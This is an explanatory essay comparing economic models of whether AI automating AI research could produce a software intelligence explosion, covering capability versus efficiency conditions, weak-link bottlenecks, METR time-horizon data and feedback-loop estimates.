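In AI research, making code run faster is close to an ideal task for many weak copies, because the laboratory can test in minutes whether the new code gives the same output and how long it takes. Fixing bugs is similar where good tests exist. A large engineering project can also suit many weak copies if its parts have their own tests, since the laboratory can then check each part separately and needs something like 300 attempts instead of a million.

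A new training method is harder to check. Someone has to run an experiment, so 1,000 proposals may need 1,000 trial runs, and a method that works in a small trial may fail in a large model. Weak researchers would produce mostly bad proposals, and some of them would pass unreliable trials. This looks like the case with the 9% ceiling, except that each check also uses scarce hardware.

Extra copies of an AI researcher seem least useful for deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next year. The laboratory can pursue only a few directions, it learns slowly whether it chose well, and a vote among copies that overlook the same things adds little.

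Most laboratories could use both weaker and stronger researchers, however, and a stronger researcher may be most valuable as a judge of the weaker ones' work. In the example with a thousand weak attempts, the checker wrongly accepted 1% of bad answers and the laboratory was right 9% of the time. If a better judge wrongly accepted only 0.1%, the laboratory would be right about half the time with the same thousand attempts.

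## What changes when capability and efficiency are modelled separately?

In a model that divides research into tasks, some of which AI cannot do, an intelligence explosion needs gains in both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli built such a model to avoid the conclusion that enough first-year students could outdo Alec Radford. He models which tasks AI can do separately from how much AI labour a laboratory has, and in the long run neither can make up for a shortage of the other.

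The model treats research as a continuum of tasks, so the share that AI can do, α (alpha), can take any value from 0 to 1. This share is what Tadepalli means by capability. Humans can do every task, and only they can do the remaining 1 − α. The human staff supplies a fixed amount of labour, *L*. A fixed stock of chips supplies effective AI labour, *X*, measured in units of one researcher's work. Because the stock is fixed, *X* can rise only if AI becomes more efficient.

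Two symbols change meaning here. In the equations for a labour explosion, *L* was all research labour and *A* was the efficiency of AI. Now *L* is human labour only, and *A* is a general level of AI technology that determines both efficiency and capability. Research output, *R*, takes the place that *L* had in Charles Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Research output depends on *task substitutability*, σ (sigma), which measures how well tasks can stand in for one another and lies between 0 and 1 in the model. When σ is near 0, the task that gets the least work limits total output. At higher values, extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little on others. But as long as σ is below 1, total output stays finite even with unlimited work on some of the tasks.

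If the laboratory assigns its labour as well as it can, and AI labour is plentiful enough that all the humans work on the tasks AI can't do, research output is

R = [α^(1/σ)·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1−α)²/L)

The first term in the brackets is the drag on output from the tasks AI does, and the second is the drag from the tasks left to humans. Output is high only if both terms are small.

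### Half the tasks or nine tenths of them

Suppose the human staff counts as one unit of labour, so *L* is 1, and research output without AI is also 1. AI can do half the tasks, and it supplies ten times as much labour as the staff. Each of the AI's tasks then gets 20 times as much labour as before. Each human task gets twice as much, because the staff now has half the work to cover. Research output rises to 3.6.

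If AI becomes a hundred times more efficient, *X* rises from 10 to 1,000 and the AI's tasks get 2,000 times as much labour as they did without AI. The human tasks still get twice as much, and output rises only from 3.6 to 4.0.

If efficiency stays where it was and AI learns to do 90% of the tasks, output rises from 3.6 to 11. The AI labour is spread over more tasks, but the staff can concentrate on the remaining tenth. With both changes, output is about 93.

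| Share of tasks AI can do | X = 10 | X = 1,000 | X = 100,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 | 9,107 | 10,000 |
| Most that any share allows | 11 | 1,001 | 100,001 | |

The last column and the last row are two ceilings. With unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

which is L/(1−α)² at σ = 0.5. The square has two sources. If AI takes over 90% of the tasks, the staff can put ten times as much work into each of the others. Those others are also only a tenth of the research, so being slow at them does a tenth as much damage.

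The other ceiling is *L* + *X*, the total amount of labour. A laboratory produces the most when it spreads all its labour evenly over all the tasks, which gives an output of exactly *L* + *X*. When *X* is 10, the laboratory reaches this ceiling once AI can do about 91% of the tasks. Beyond that point, AI labour is spread so thinly that humans do best to go back to helping with tasks AI could do alone. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 91% to 99.9% would therefore add nothing to output.

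Whether output rises more from extra AI labour or from a smaller human-only share therefore depends on the laboratory's starting point. In the first cell of the table, 1% more AI labour raises output by 0.09%, while cutting the human-only share by 1% raises it by 1.6%. At 90% automation with the same *X*, the figures are about 0.9% and 0.02%. Automating more of its work moved the laboratory from a shortage of capability to a shortage of labour.

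Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, had already separated the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. His model has no feedback loop and describes a laboratory, in any field, with a fixed budget. In the short run, a 1% rise in the machines' productivity speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by their share of the research budget. If machines account for 9% of spending, progress speeds up by 0.09%. That share falls as machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, because the laboratory moves its money to the tasks that are still slow.

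### Two conditions for an explosion

To turn these ceilings into conditions for an explosion, Tadepalli assumes that better technology raises each of them at a steady rate:

X = c·Z·A^η

1 − α = A^(−μ)

*Z* is the stock of chips and *c* is a constant. The exponents η (eta) and μ (mu) measure how much advances in technology improve efficiency and capability, respectively. A 1% rise in *A* gives η% more AI labour from the same chips and shrinks the human-only share by μ%.

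Once AI labour far exceeds human labour, the ceiling L + X rises in proportion to A^η. The other ceiling rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research output has to stay under both, so in the long run it follows whichever rises more slowly. Let *m* be the smaller of the two exponents. Putting A^m in place of *R* in the growth equation and dividing by *A* gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λm − β)

Growth keeps accelerating only if λm is greater than β. Because *m* is the smaller exponent, both of these have to hold:

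λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1−σ)·β (capability)

If η is 1, the first condition is λ > β, the same as for a labour explosion. The second condition is new, and it gets easier to meet as σ approaches 1, because a shortage of work on the human tasks then matters less.

The following table uses invented values to show what happens when one condition fails. The laboratory starts with half the tasks automated and *X* = 10. The other parameters are λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, so an explosion requires η above 0.83 and μ above 0.42. Each entry is the growth rate of *A* as a multiple of its starting value.

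| Effect of each tenfold rise in A | After a 10-fold rise | After a 1,000-fold rise | After a millionfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour × 10, human-only share cut to a quarter (both conditions hold) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| AI labour × 10, human-only share halved (only the efficiency condition holds) | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| AI labour × 5, human-only share cut to a quarter (only the capability condition holds) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.61 |

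In the second row, AI labour grows exactly as fast as in the first. After a thousandfold rise in *A*, the laboratory has 10,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, but AI still can't do about 6% of the tasks. Research output is 68 times its starting level, which is not enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

In the third row, AI quickly learns to do almost everything, but the laboratory runs short of AI labour. In the extreme case where efficiency never improves, *X* stays at 10 and research output can never pass 11, however versatile the AI becomes. A fixed AI workforce, like a fixed human one, can't sustain exponential growth.

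Growth in the third row speeds up at first, by nearly a fifth, and falls back to its starting rate only after roughly a thousandfold improvement. This happens because the laboratory begins with plenty of AI labour for the few tasks AI can do, and each newly automated task puts more of it to use. A forecaster who saw only this stage could easily mistake it for an explosion. Tadepalli counts an acceleration as an explosion only if it continues as *A* grows without limit, so this temporary rise doesn't qualify.

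That definition also makes his result less relevant to the near future than it sounds. Over any limited period, growth in research output depends on a weighted average of the two kinds of gain, so a large gain in one can offset a small gain in the other. The slower gain determines the growth rate by itself only in the limit. A laboratory that failed one of the conditions could still make very fast progress for several years.

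### Weak links

Economists call tasks that combine in this way *weak links*, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that can invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that economic growth would accelerate only after automation had removed the vast majority of the weak links.

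In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that 87% of productivity growth in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over another task. Most of the growth came from using fast-improving machines for more of the work. Improving machines only at the tasks they already did would have contributed little, because the other tasks would have been weak links that held the economy back.

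This is the best historical support for the claim that efficiency alone isn't enough, but the 87% figure is fragile. Jones and Tonetti had no data on which tasks were automated in which year, so they asked ChatGPT for estimates, which they call a heroic measurement. The result also depends on σ, which they set at 0.3. At 0.1, the lost growth is 57%, and at 0.5 it exceeds all the growth that occurred. In the computer industry, freezing automation in 1987 would have removed only about 20% of later growth, and AI research may resemble that industry more than it resembles the average business.

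They also work out how much the economy would gain if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and no better at the rest. If those tasks account for a share *s* of all spending, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Infinite productivity at a third of the economy's work, their rough figure for all cognitive labour, would raise output by only 18% at σ = 0.3 and 50% at σ = 0.5. Tadepalli's research formula behaves the same way. In the first cell of the research output table, AI's tasks have a share of 1/11 in this sense, so unlimited AI labour would multiply output by only 1.1, from 3.6 to 4.0.

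Weak links can make the effect of automation look small for a long time and then very large. At σ = 0.5, unlimited AI labour on half of research tasks multiplies output by four, while raising the automated share from 90% to 99% multiplies the ceiling on output by 100. The ceiling also depends heavily on σ. With 90% of tasks automated, it is about 27 times human output at Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 and 100 times at 0.5. Nobody has measured σ for human and AI labour in AI research, so any value used is borrowed from elsewhere.

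### Apples out of reach

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, assume an unlimited supply of AI labour. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. Humans can reach every apple but pick slowly. Robots, which represent AI, are cheap and fast but can reach only the apples below a certain height.

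Let *h* be the share of apples within the robots' reach, and let *x* stand for spending and *r* for the rate at which that spending finds apples, with subscripts for humans and AI. The share of apples still on the tree is then

h·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1−h)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term represents the low apples, which both humans and AI can pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only humans can pick. The second term stays the same however much the laboratory spends on AI.

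Suppose the robots can reach only the lower half of the apples but pick them ten times as fast as humans for the same money. It pays to spend only on robots until they have picked eight ninths of the low apples, which is 44% of the tree. The same sum spent on humans would have picked 20%. If that sum is spent on robots again, they pick only another 5% of the tree, while humans would now pick 11%. Cunningham and Shetty write that you can't get two weeks of labour by running an agent twice.

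Cunningham and Shetty think this describes AI systems in early 2026 fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but most were adjustments to existing settings. Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that agents could do the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on such a problem before getting stuck.

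Further evidence comes from a public competition to train a model as good as GPT-2 in the shortest time, where entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%. Two contributions from AI systems, which replaced slow code with faster equivalents, saved about 1% each. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because Muon appeared in 2024, when training still took half an hour, and the AI contributions came later, when fewer improvements were left to find. All of this evidence predates the models released since March 2026, which may do better.

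In this model, progress jumps when a new AI system arrives, then returns to its old pace until a better system comes along. In Tadepalli's model the effect lasts, because the same tasks come up in every round of research. An AI that can fix bugs, for example, saves staff time as long as there are bugs. His model seems right for routine work that never runs out, while the apple tree model seems right for the search for improvements to a single algorithm. The apple tree model also seems to fit the repeated attempts on Erdős's conjectures, where Astra solved a few and then almost no more, apparently because no easy ones were left.

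Cunningham and Shetty then let the robots grow. Each generation of AI picks every apple it can reach, and the next generation is taller in proportion to the total number picked so far. Growth continues without human help if the number of apples in the next stretch of the tree, multiplied by the height gained from each apple, is greater than 1. If the apples thin out just above the robots' reach, growth fades until humans pick some of the higher ones.

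An explosion in this model depends entirely on capability. Extra robots are useless after the low apples are gone, so each round needs a robot that can reach higher than the last. Cunningham and Shetty therefore agree with Tadepalli that more AI labour isn't enough by itself. They disagree with Tadepalli about whether a shortage of AI labour could stop an explosion. Under Cunningham and Shetty's assumptions, it never does. Ignoring that shortage is harmless when AI can do half the tasks and *X* is 1,000, because more AI labour would then add almost nothing. It would be a serious mistake if AI could do 90% of the tasks and *X* were 10.

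### If AI could do every task

Tadepalli writes the human-only share as A^(−μ), which approaches zero but never reaches it. His conclusion that an explosion needs gains in capability depends on this. If AI could do every task once technology reached some finite level, research output would become L + X, the ceiling on capability would be gone, and growth would accelerate whenever λη was greater than β. Cheaper copies of the same AI would then be enough, as in a labour explosion.

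The efficiency gains made before that point would still matter, even if they had seemed to achieve little. In the second row of the growth table, the laboratory has 10,000 units of AI labour after a thousandfold improvement, but its research output is only 247 because AI can't do 6% of the tasks. If the next model could do those tasks as efficiently as the others, output would jump to 10,001. The growth rate would go from 40% of its starting value to 3.7 times that value, then keep rising. A gain in capability would start this explosion, but most of the labour would come from years of earlier efficiency gains.

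Tadepalli's result doesn't contradict Eth and Davidson's, which applies only once AI can do all the research. He says his model is unsuited to full automation and that anyone who expects full automation within a few years needs a different model.

At the other extreme, AI might never be able to do some of the tasks. If 5% of them stayed human permanently, research output at σ = 0.5 could not exceed 400 times what the staff could do alone. There would be no explosion by Tadepalli's definition, but with λ at 0.6, a 400-fold rise in research output would still make progress about 36 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

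Jones and Tonetti simulate all three possibilities for the whole economy: some tasks that AI never learns, a human share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and full automation by some date. If machines improve at the rate they have in ordinary businesses, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, income goes to infinity before 2060 unless there are some tasks that AI never learns.

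These dates are a poor guide to an AI laboratory, where efficiency improves far faster than in either simulation and few tasks involve physical work. But a laboratory close to full automation probably couldn't tell from its own growth which of the three paths it was on. Davidson and colleagues also find, in their model of several research sectors, that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

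### Better work on the same task

Tadepalli counts better work on an automated task as efficiency, so a laboratory could meet the efficiency condition without running more copies if each copy did its existing tasks much better. His result shows that the amount of useful work per chip has to grow for an explosion to happen, and smarter AI could achieve that without a larger number of AI researchers.

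Within each task, the model therefore still lets quantity substitute for quality. Once AI can choose research directions about as well as an average researcher, the model treats a brilliant choice as worth some number of average ones. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

The same problem applies to human labour, because he measures all labour on a task in one unit. If Radford and a first-year student both work on choosing experiments, their contributions add up, so enough students could replace Radford at that task. The model also assumes that programmers whose work AI has taken over can move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as anyone. Much of the gain from automation in the worked example comes from this move. If only a fixed fraction of the staff could do the remaining work, the human ceiling would be lower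 but would rise just as fast, and the conditions would be the same. If fewer and fewer people could do the remaining work, the ceiling would rise more slowly and the capability condition would be harder to meet.

Another simplification is to assume that AI is equally efficient at every task it can do. Benjamin Jones lets productivity vary across tasks and shows that the tasks AI is least productive at then matter most. Suppose AI is a million times as productive as a human at half of its tasks and only as productive as a human at the other half. If bottlenecks are as strong as σ = 0.5 implies, research proceeds as if AI were about four times as productive as a human at all of them. A huge efficiency gain in writing code can therefore barely change the overall efficiency that matters for the loop.

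This matters for newly automated tasks, for example. In Tadepalli's model, AI is as efficient at a task it has just learned as at one it learned long ago, so automation brings an immediate gain. In Jones and Tonetti's, a firm hands a task to machines when they become as cheap as people, so the switch itself brings no gain, and the benefit comes later as the machines continue to improve. If AI research works like that, output would climb gradually from 247 to 10,001 instead of jumping.

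Capability would also depend partly on efficiency. If an AI needs a million attempts to complete a task, it can't do that task in practice. If each attempt took a thousandth of the compute, and the laboratory could reliably check the results, it might hand the task over to AI without needing a smarter model. This is least likely to work for choosing a research direction, which is hard to check and will probably be among the last tasks humans hand over.

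Cunningham and colleagues multiply three responses: how much progress extra research brings, how much extra research comes from more capable AI, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. This approach requires less theory than Tadepalli's because it makes no assumptions about tasks, but they say they have almost no evidence on the second response, because studies of how much AI helps researchers don't report it in a usable form. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls it the most uncertain relationship of all. Tadepalli uses tasks to try to fill that gap with a theory of why more capable AI would lead to more research.

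His efficiency condition assumes, as the older models do, that the parallelisation penalty stays the same however large the workforce becomes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes that assumption. If each doubling of labour helps less than the last, a value of η that satisfies λη > β at first might stop doing so later. The Epoch AI essay still concludes that automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

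Finally, in Tadepalli's model, a single level of technology, *A*, drives both kinds of gain in fixed proportions. A real laboratory can choose which to work on. If it had AI that could do nearly everything but too few chips to run it on, it could move researchers from training more capable models to reducing the compute that existing ones need. If its AI needed little compute but kept getting stuck on the same few tasks, it could do the opposite. The slower gain would then hold the laboratory back less than the two conditions imply, provided that extra research on it still produced improvements.

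## Which kind of progress is fast enough?

Tadepalli estimates that AI has recently been gaining capability easily fast enough for a software intelligence explosion, while its efficiency has been improving only just fast enough. His two conditions use the exponents η, μ and β, which describe how efficiency, capability and the difficulty of research change as the level of technology, *A*, rises. Because *A* has no natural unit, nobody can measure any of the three exponents by itself, so he reaches his estimates by restating the conditions in terms of measurable quantities.

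Their ratios are easier to measure. Suppose research input and technology both grew at steady rates over some period, g_R and g_A. Growth in technology stays steady only if the extra research exactly makes up for ideas getting harder to find, so

λ·g_R = β·g_A

Efficiency grows η times as fast as technology. If g_E is its growth rate, then g_E = η·g_A, and combining the two equations removes *A*:

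λη/β = g_E/g_R

Tadepalli calls this ratio the *efficiency returns*. It has to be above 1, which means that efficiency has to have grown faster than research input. His central estimate is

efficiency returns = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

Both figures are continuously compounded yearly rates, so doubling every year would be a rate of 0.69. At these rates, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research input, which he measures by the number of staff at frontier laboratories, grew about 2.4-fold. Doubling the research input would then make AI 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing down.

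### From task lengths to capability

The same reasoning gives a ratio for capability:

capability returns = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks)/((1 − σ)·g_R)

Nobody outside the AI labs can observe the human-only share. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore estimates the share from *time horizons*.

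METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software and research tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an estimated 50% chance of success. METR measures length in human time, so a model that becomes ten times cheaper or faster but solves no new tasks keeps the same horizon. In that respect, the horizon measures capability, not throughput. Since 2023, the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days, or grown nearly sevenfold a year.

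To convert horizons into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The human-only share is then the share of research hours that people spend on the longer tasks. He also assumes that these hours follow a Pareto distribution above a certain task length, so each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human-only work. The fraction depends on an index, *k*, which he estimates at 1.31, meaning that each doubling removes 60%. If 40% of research hours were still human-only, one doubling would leave 16% and a second about 6%.

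Some of the growth in horizons came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of hardware were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software. This is the share of algorithmic progress (1.27 a year) in the sum of algorithmic progress and growth in training compute (1.27 + 1.50 a year).

| Step | Calculation | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the time horizon | Doubling every 131 days | 1.93 |
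| Growth due to software | 1.93 × 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Rate at which the human-only share shrinks | 0.89 × 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Rate needed for an explosion | (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 | 0.34 |

Dividing the third rate by the fourth gives capability returns of about 3.4, or 3.45 with Tadepalli's unrounded inputs. The 0.61 is σ, which he takes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation. With these values, doubling the research input would shrink the human-only share by a factor of 2.5 and raise the ceiling on research output 11-fold. Actual output would rise that much only if AI labour were unlimited.

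### The simulation

To see how much the uncertainty in his six inputs matters, Tadepalli ran a simulation that drew them all at random 200,000 times, each from a range meant to cover the published evidence.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The capability condition holds in 85% of the draws and the efficiency condition in 56%. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws. The median for capability returns is 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, mainly because the ranges for *k* and σ extend further below his central values than above them.

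Tadepalli warns that 49% is a share of draws from ranges he chose, not the probability of an explosion. The data he used are noisy and come from a period when humans did most of the research. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

He also calculates how much learning the true value of an input would reduce the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24%. There are no explosions in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, while both conditions hold in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

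Based on these results, he suggests that regulators could focus on efficiency. At his central estimate, cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. But the 95% interval for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a cut that size could be unnecessary or far too small.

### Why efficiency is hard to measure

The 0.92 figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. The last column of the table shows each estimate divided by 0.86, which is what the efficiency returns would be if that estimate were right.

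| Evidence | Growth rate per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in training language models that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The simulation rarely draws a value outside the range from 0.42 to 2.02, so it almost never draws 0.09. If it drew from each of the four estimates separately, with the same weights, the efficiency condition would hold about as often as before (in 57% of draws, by a rough calculation). But a sixth of the draws would have almost no efficiency progress, making an explosion impossible in those draws.

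The lowest estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, and only a factor of about 2.6 was the same at every scale.

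Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to explain why this matters when hardware is fixed. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then help only a laboratory with enough compute to use them. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling both raises it to 40,000, but doubling algorithm quality alone leaves it at 10,000. A forecaster who looked at a period when both were growing might wrongly expect better algorithms to keep raising capability after compute stopped growing.

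They also offer a more optimistic explanation. Laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected their training runs to keep growing. Laboratories with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for other methods, as academic groups with little compute already do.

The figure of 0.09 is probably too low for a laboratory that has a lot of compute, since it can still use methods that help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's group estimates that training efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With Tadepalli's figure for research input, those rates would mean efficiency returns of about 0.5 and 1.1.

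The highest of the four estimates is the only one that measures the cost of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can afford. But it relies on prices. Tadepalli notes that the price of reaching a given score has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge. A second study by Gundlach's group removes the effect of hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, which leaves a fall of roughly threefold a year. That figure is based on a small number of open models over about a year and a half.

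Companies can also make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it. They can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it to imitate a large one (distillation). Both methods look like efficiency gains in price data. But a laboratory with fixed hardware would have to take the extra training compute from something else, so it could not keep doing this indefinitely.

Better data causes a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Filtering a model's training text probably gives a one-time boost. Laboratories can keep buying or generating data for the later stages of training, but a count of researchers doesn't include that spending. If much of the measured progress came from data, staff numbers understate the effort it took, and the true returns to that effort are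 lower.

Other evidence suggests that efficiency is growing much faster than in any of Tadepalli's four sources. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls tenfold a year once every stage of training is included. Dividing that rate by Tadepalli's research input gives returns of about 2.7. Needing less compute to train a model doesn't automatically mean needing less to run it, as Davidson and Houlden's conversion rates showed, but returns that high would leave much more room for an explosion.

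### Research input

Research input is almost as hard to measure. If it includes compute for experiments, Tadepalli's figure rises from 0.86 to 1.15 and efficiency returns fall to 0.8. He also mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only 23% a year, which would put efficiency returns above 4. There is a case for counting the whole sector, because three of the four efficiency estimates describe progress across the field rather than in a few frontier laboratories.

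The periods don't match either. The staff numbers start in late 2022, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the other three estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012. The derivation of the ratio requires research and technology to grow steadily over the same period. If staff numbers grew more slowly before ChatGPT, as seems likely, dividing the older estimates by recent staff growth makes the returns look too low.

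Tadepalli also assumes that AI supplied only a small part of research labour during the period he studies. That assumption is getting less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Fifteen long tasks

Capability returns of 3.45 leave a much larger margin for error, but the evidence behind them is thin too. Tadepalli estimates *k* from 96 tasks that METR has timed people doing. Only 15 took longer than four hours, and those 15 determine the estimate. If he fits all the tasks longer than one hour instead, *k* falls from 1.31 to 0.52.

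A value of 0.52 would reduce capability returns to about 1.4, which is still enough. A σ of 0, with everything else unchanged, would also reduce them to about 1.4. Both changes together would reduce them to about 0.5.

METR's longest task with a measured time took 18.5 hours, but some research projects take months. If long projects account for more research time than METR's tasks suggest, each doubling of the horizon automates less of the remaining work and *k* is too high. Tadepalli compares his figure of 1.31 with a fit to 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which gives 1.34. However, that fit counts tasks rather than hours, and in an exact Pareto distribution the index for hours is lower by 1, because long tasks take up a larger share of hours than of tasks. An index of 0.34 would put capability returns at about 0.9, just below the threshold. Those occupations are mostly far from AI research,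 so this is only a weak reason to expect returns below the threshold, but the comparison doesn't support 1.31 either.

The two conditions are also less independent than they are in the simulation, because the software share of horizon growth depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress. If training efficiency improved at only 0.09 a year, software would account for about 6% of horizon growth instead of 46%. Capability returns would then fall to about 0.4, and both conditions would fail.

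A more basic problem is that task length is a poor measure of some kinds of difficulty. A senior researcher might take an hour to decide which of ten experiments to run, while a junior engineer might take a week to convert old code to a new format. Tadepalli's method rates the decision as the easier task and implies that AI can do it first. But research taste could remain a bottleneck long after time horizons reach weeks or months. METR's tasks don't test research taste well because they are automatically scored, have a clear scope and require little outside context.

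The futurist Ramez Naam points to a large difference between AI performance on METR's tasks and in real research. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three hours. In OpenAI's published data on its own research, its models reached 80% reliability without human help only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. That figure is the average for the first seven months of 2026, and July's results were similar.

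Tadepalli's ratio uses only the growth rate, so the difference in level would not affect it, but the apparent lack of growth would. If the horizon for real research tasks had stopped rising, the human-only share would have stopped shrinking and capability returns would be zero. Seven months is a short period, though, and as AI improves, researchers may give it harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

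### Multiplying the links in the loop

Cunningham and colleagues make no assumptions about tasks. They draw the loop as a graph whose arrows connect quantities such as algorithmic efficiency, AI capability and research effort. Each arrow has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the quantity at its head changes when the quantity at its tail rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, and the strengths of multiple loops add up.

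The basic version has two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly affect the discovery of new ones. The strength of this loop, measured as an elasticity, is usually below 1 because ideas get harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the two strengths add up to more than 1. For example, if the first loop has a strength of 0.5, the strength of the second must be above 0.5.

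This rearranges into the three-part condition mentioned earlier:

(returns to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the returns to research from an estimate that training efficiency triples each year. They assume that research input, including compute for experiments, also triples, so the returns are 1.

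They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In past data, a 2.7-fold rise in training compute went with a gain of about 6.5 points. They assume that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient has the same effect. If returns to research are 1, research effort must also rise 2.7-fold over those 6.5 points for progress to sustain itself, or about 15% per point.

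To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Sonnet was released, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs.

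Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Gains of that size over the same 16 points would give the loop about a seventh to a quarter of the necessary strength. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain for research as a whole, because research also depends on inputs other than labour.

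However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, did much more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If half the fourfold gain had come from the last four points, the recent rate would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues say that a self-sustaining acceleration could still begin soon.

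They also suggest estimating the missing response from a laboratory's spending. Based on studies of the trade-off between training and inference compute, one more point on the index is worth roughly as much as 16% to 35% more copies of the old model. The effect on research then depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If a point is worth 35% more copies, that share would have to be about half before the loop could sustain itself. If it is worth only 16% more, even the whole budget would not be enough. No laboratory publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

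### Adding a loop for cheaper AI

An extended version of the graph includes another loop, in which better methods for running AI add AI labour, which then helps to improve both training and running. This loop adds to the capability loop, so the total could exceed the threshold even if the capability loop alone did not.

Cunningham and colleagues think the extra loop is currently weak, based on a METR study of the competition to speed up the training of a small language model. Each 1% improvement by human contributors cost roughly $2,500. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, so more or cheaper copies of them would have added little.

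### A doubling of the pace

According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, METR concluded in a later study that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Critics mentioned in *Iron Makes Iron* object that Anthropic redacted much of the data, and that its spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

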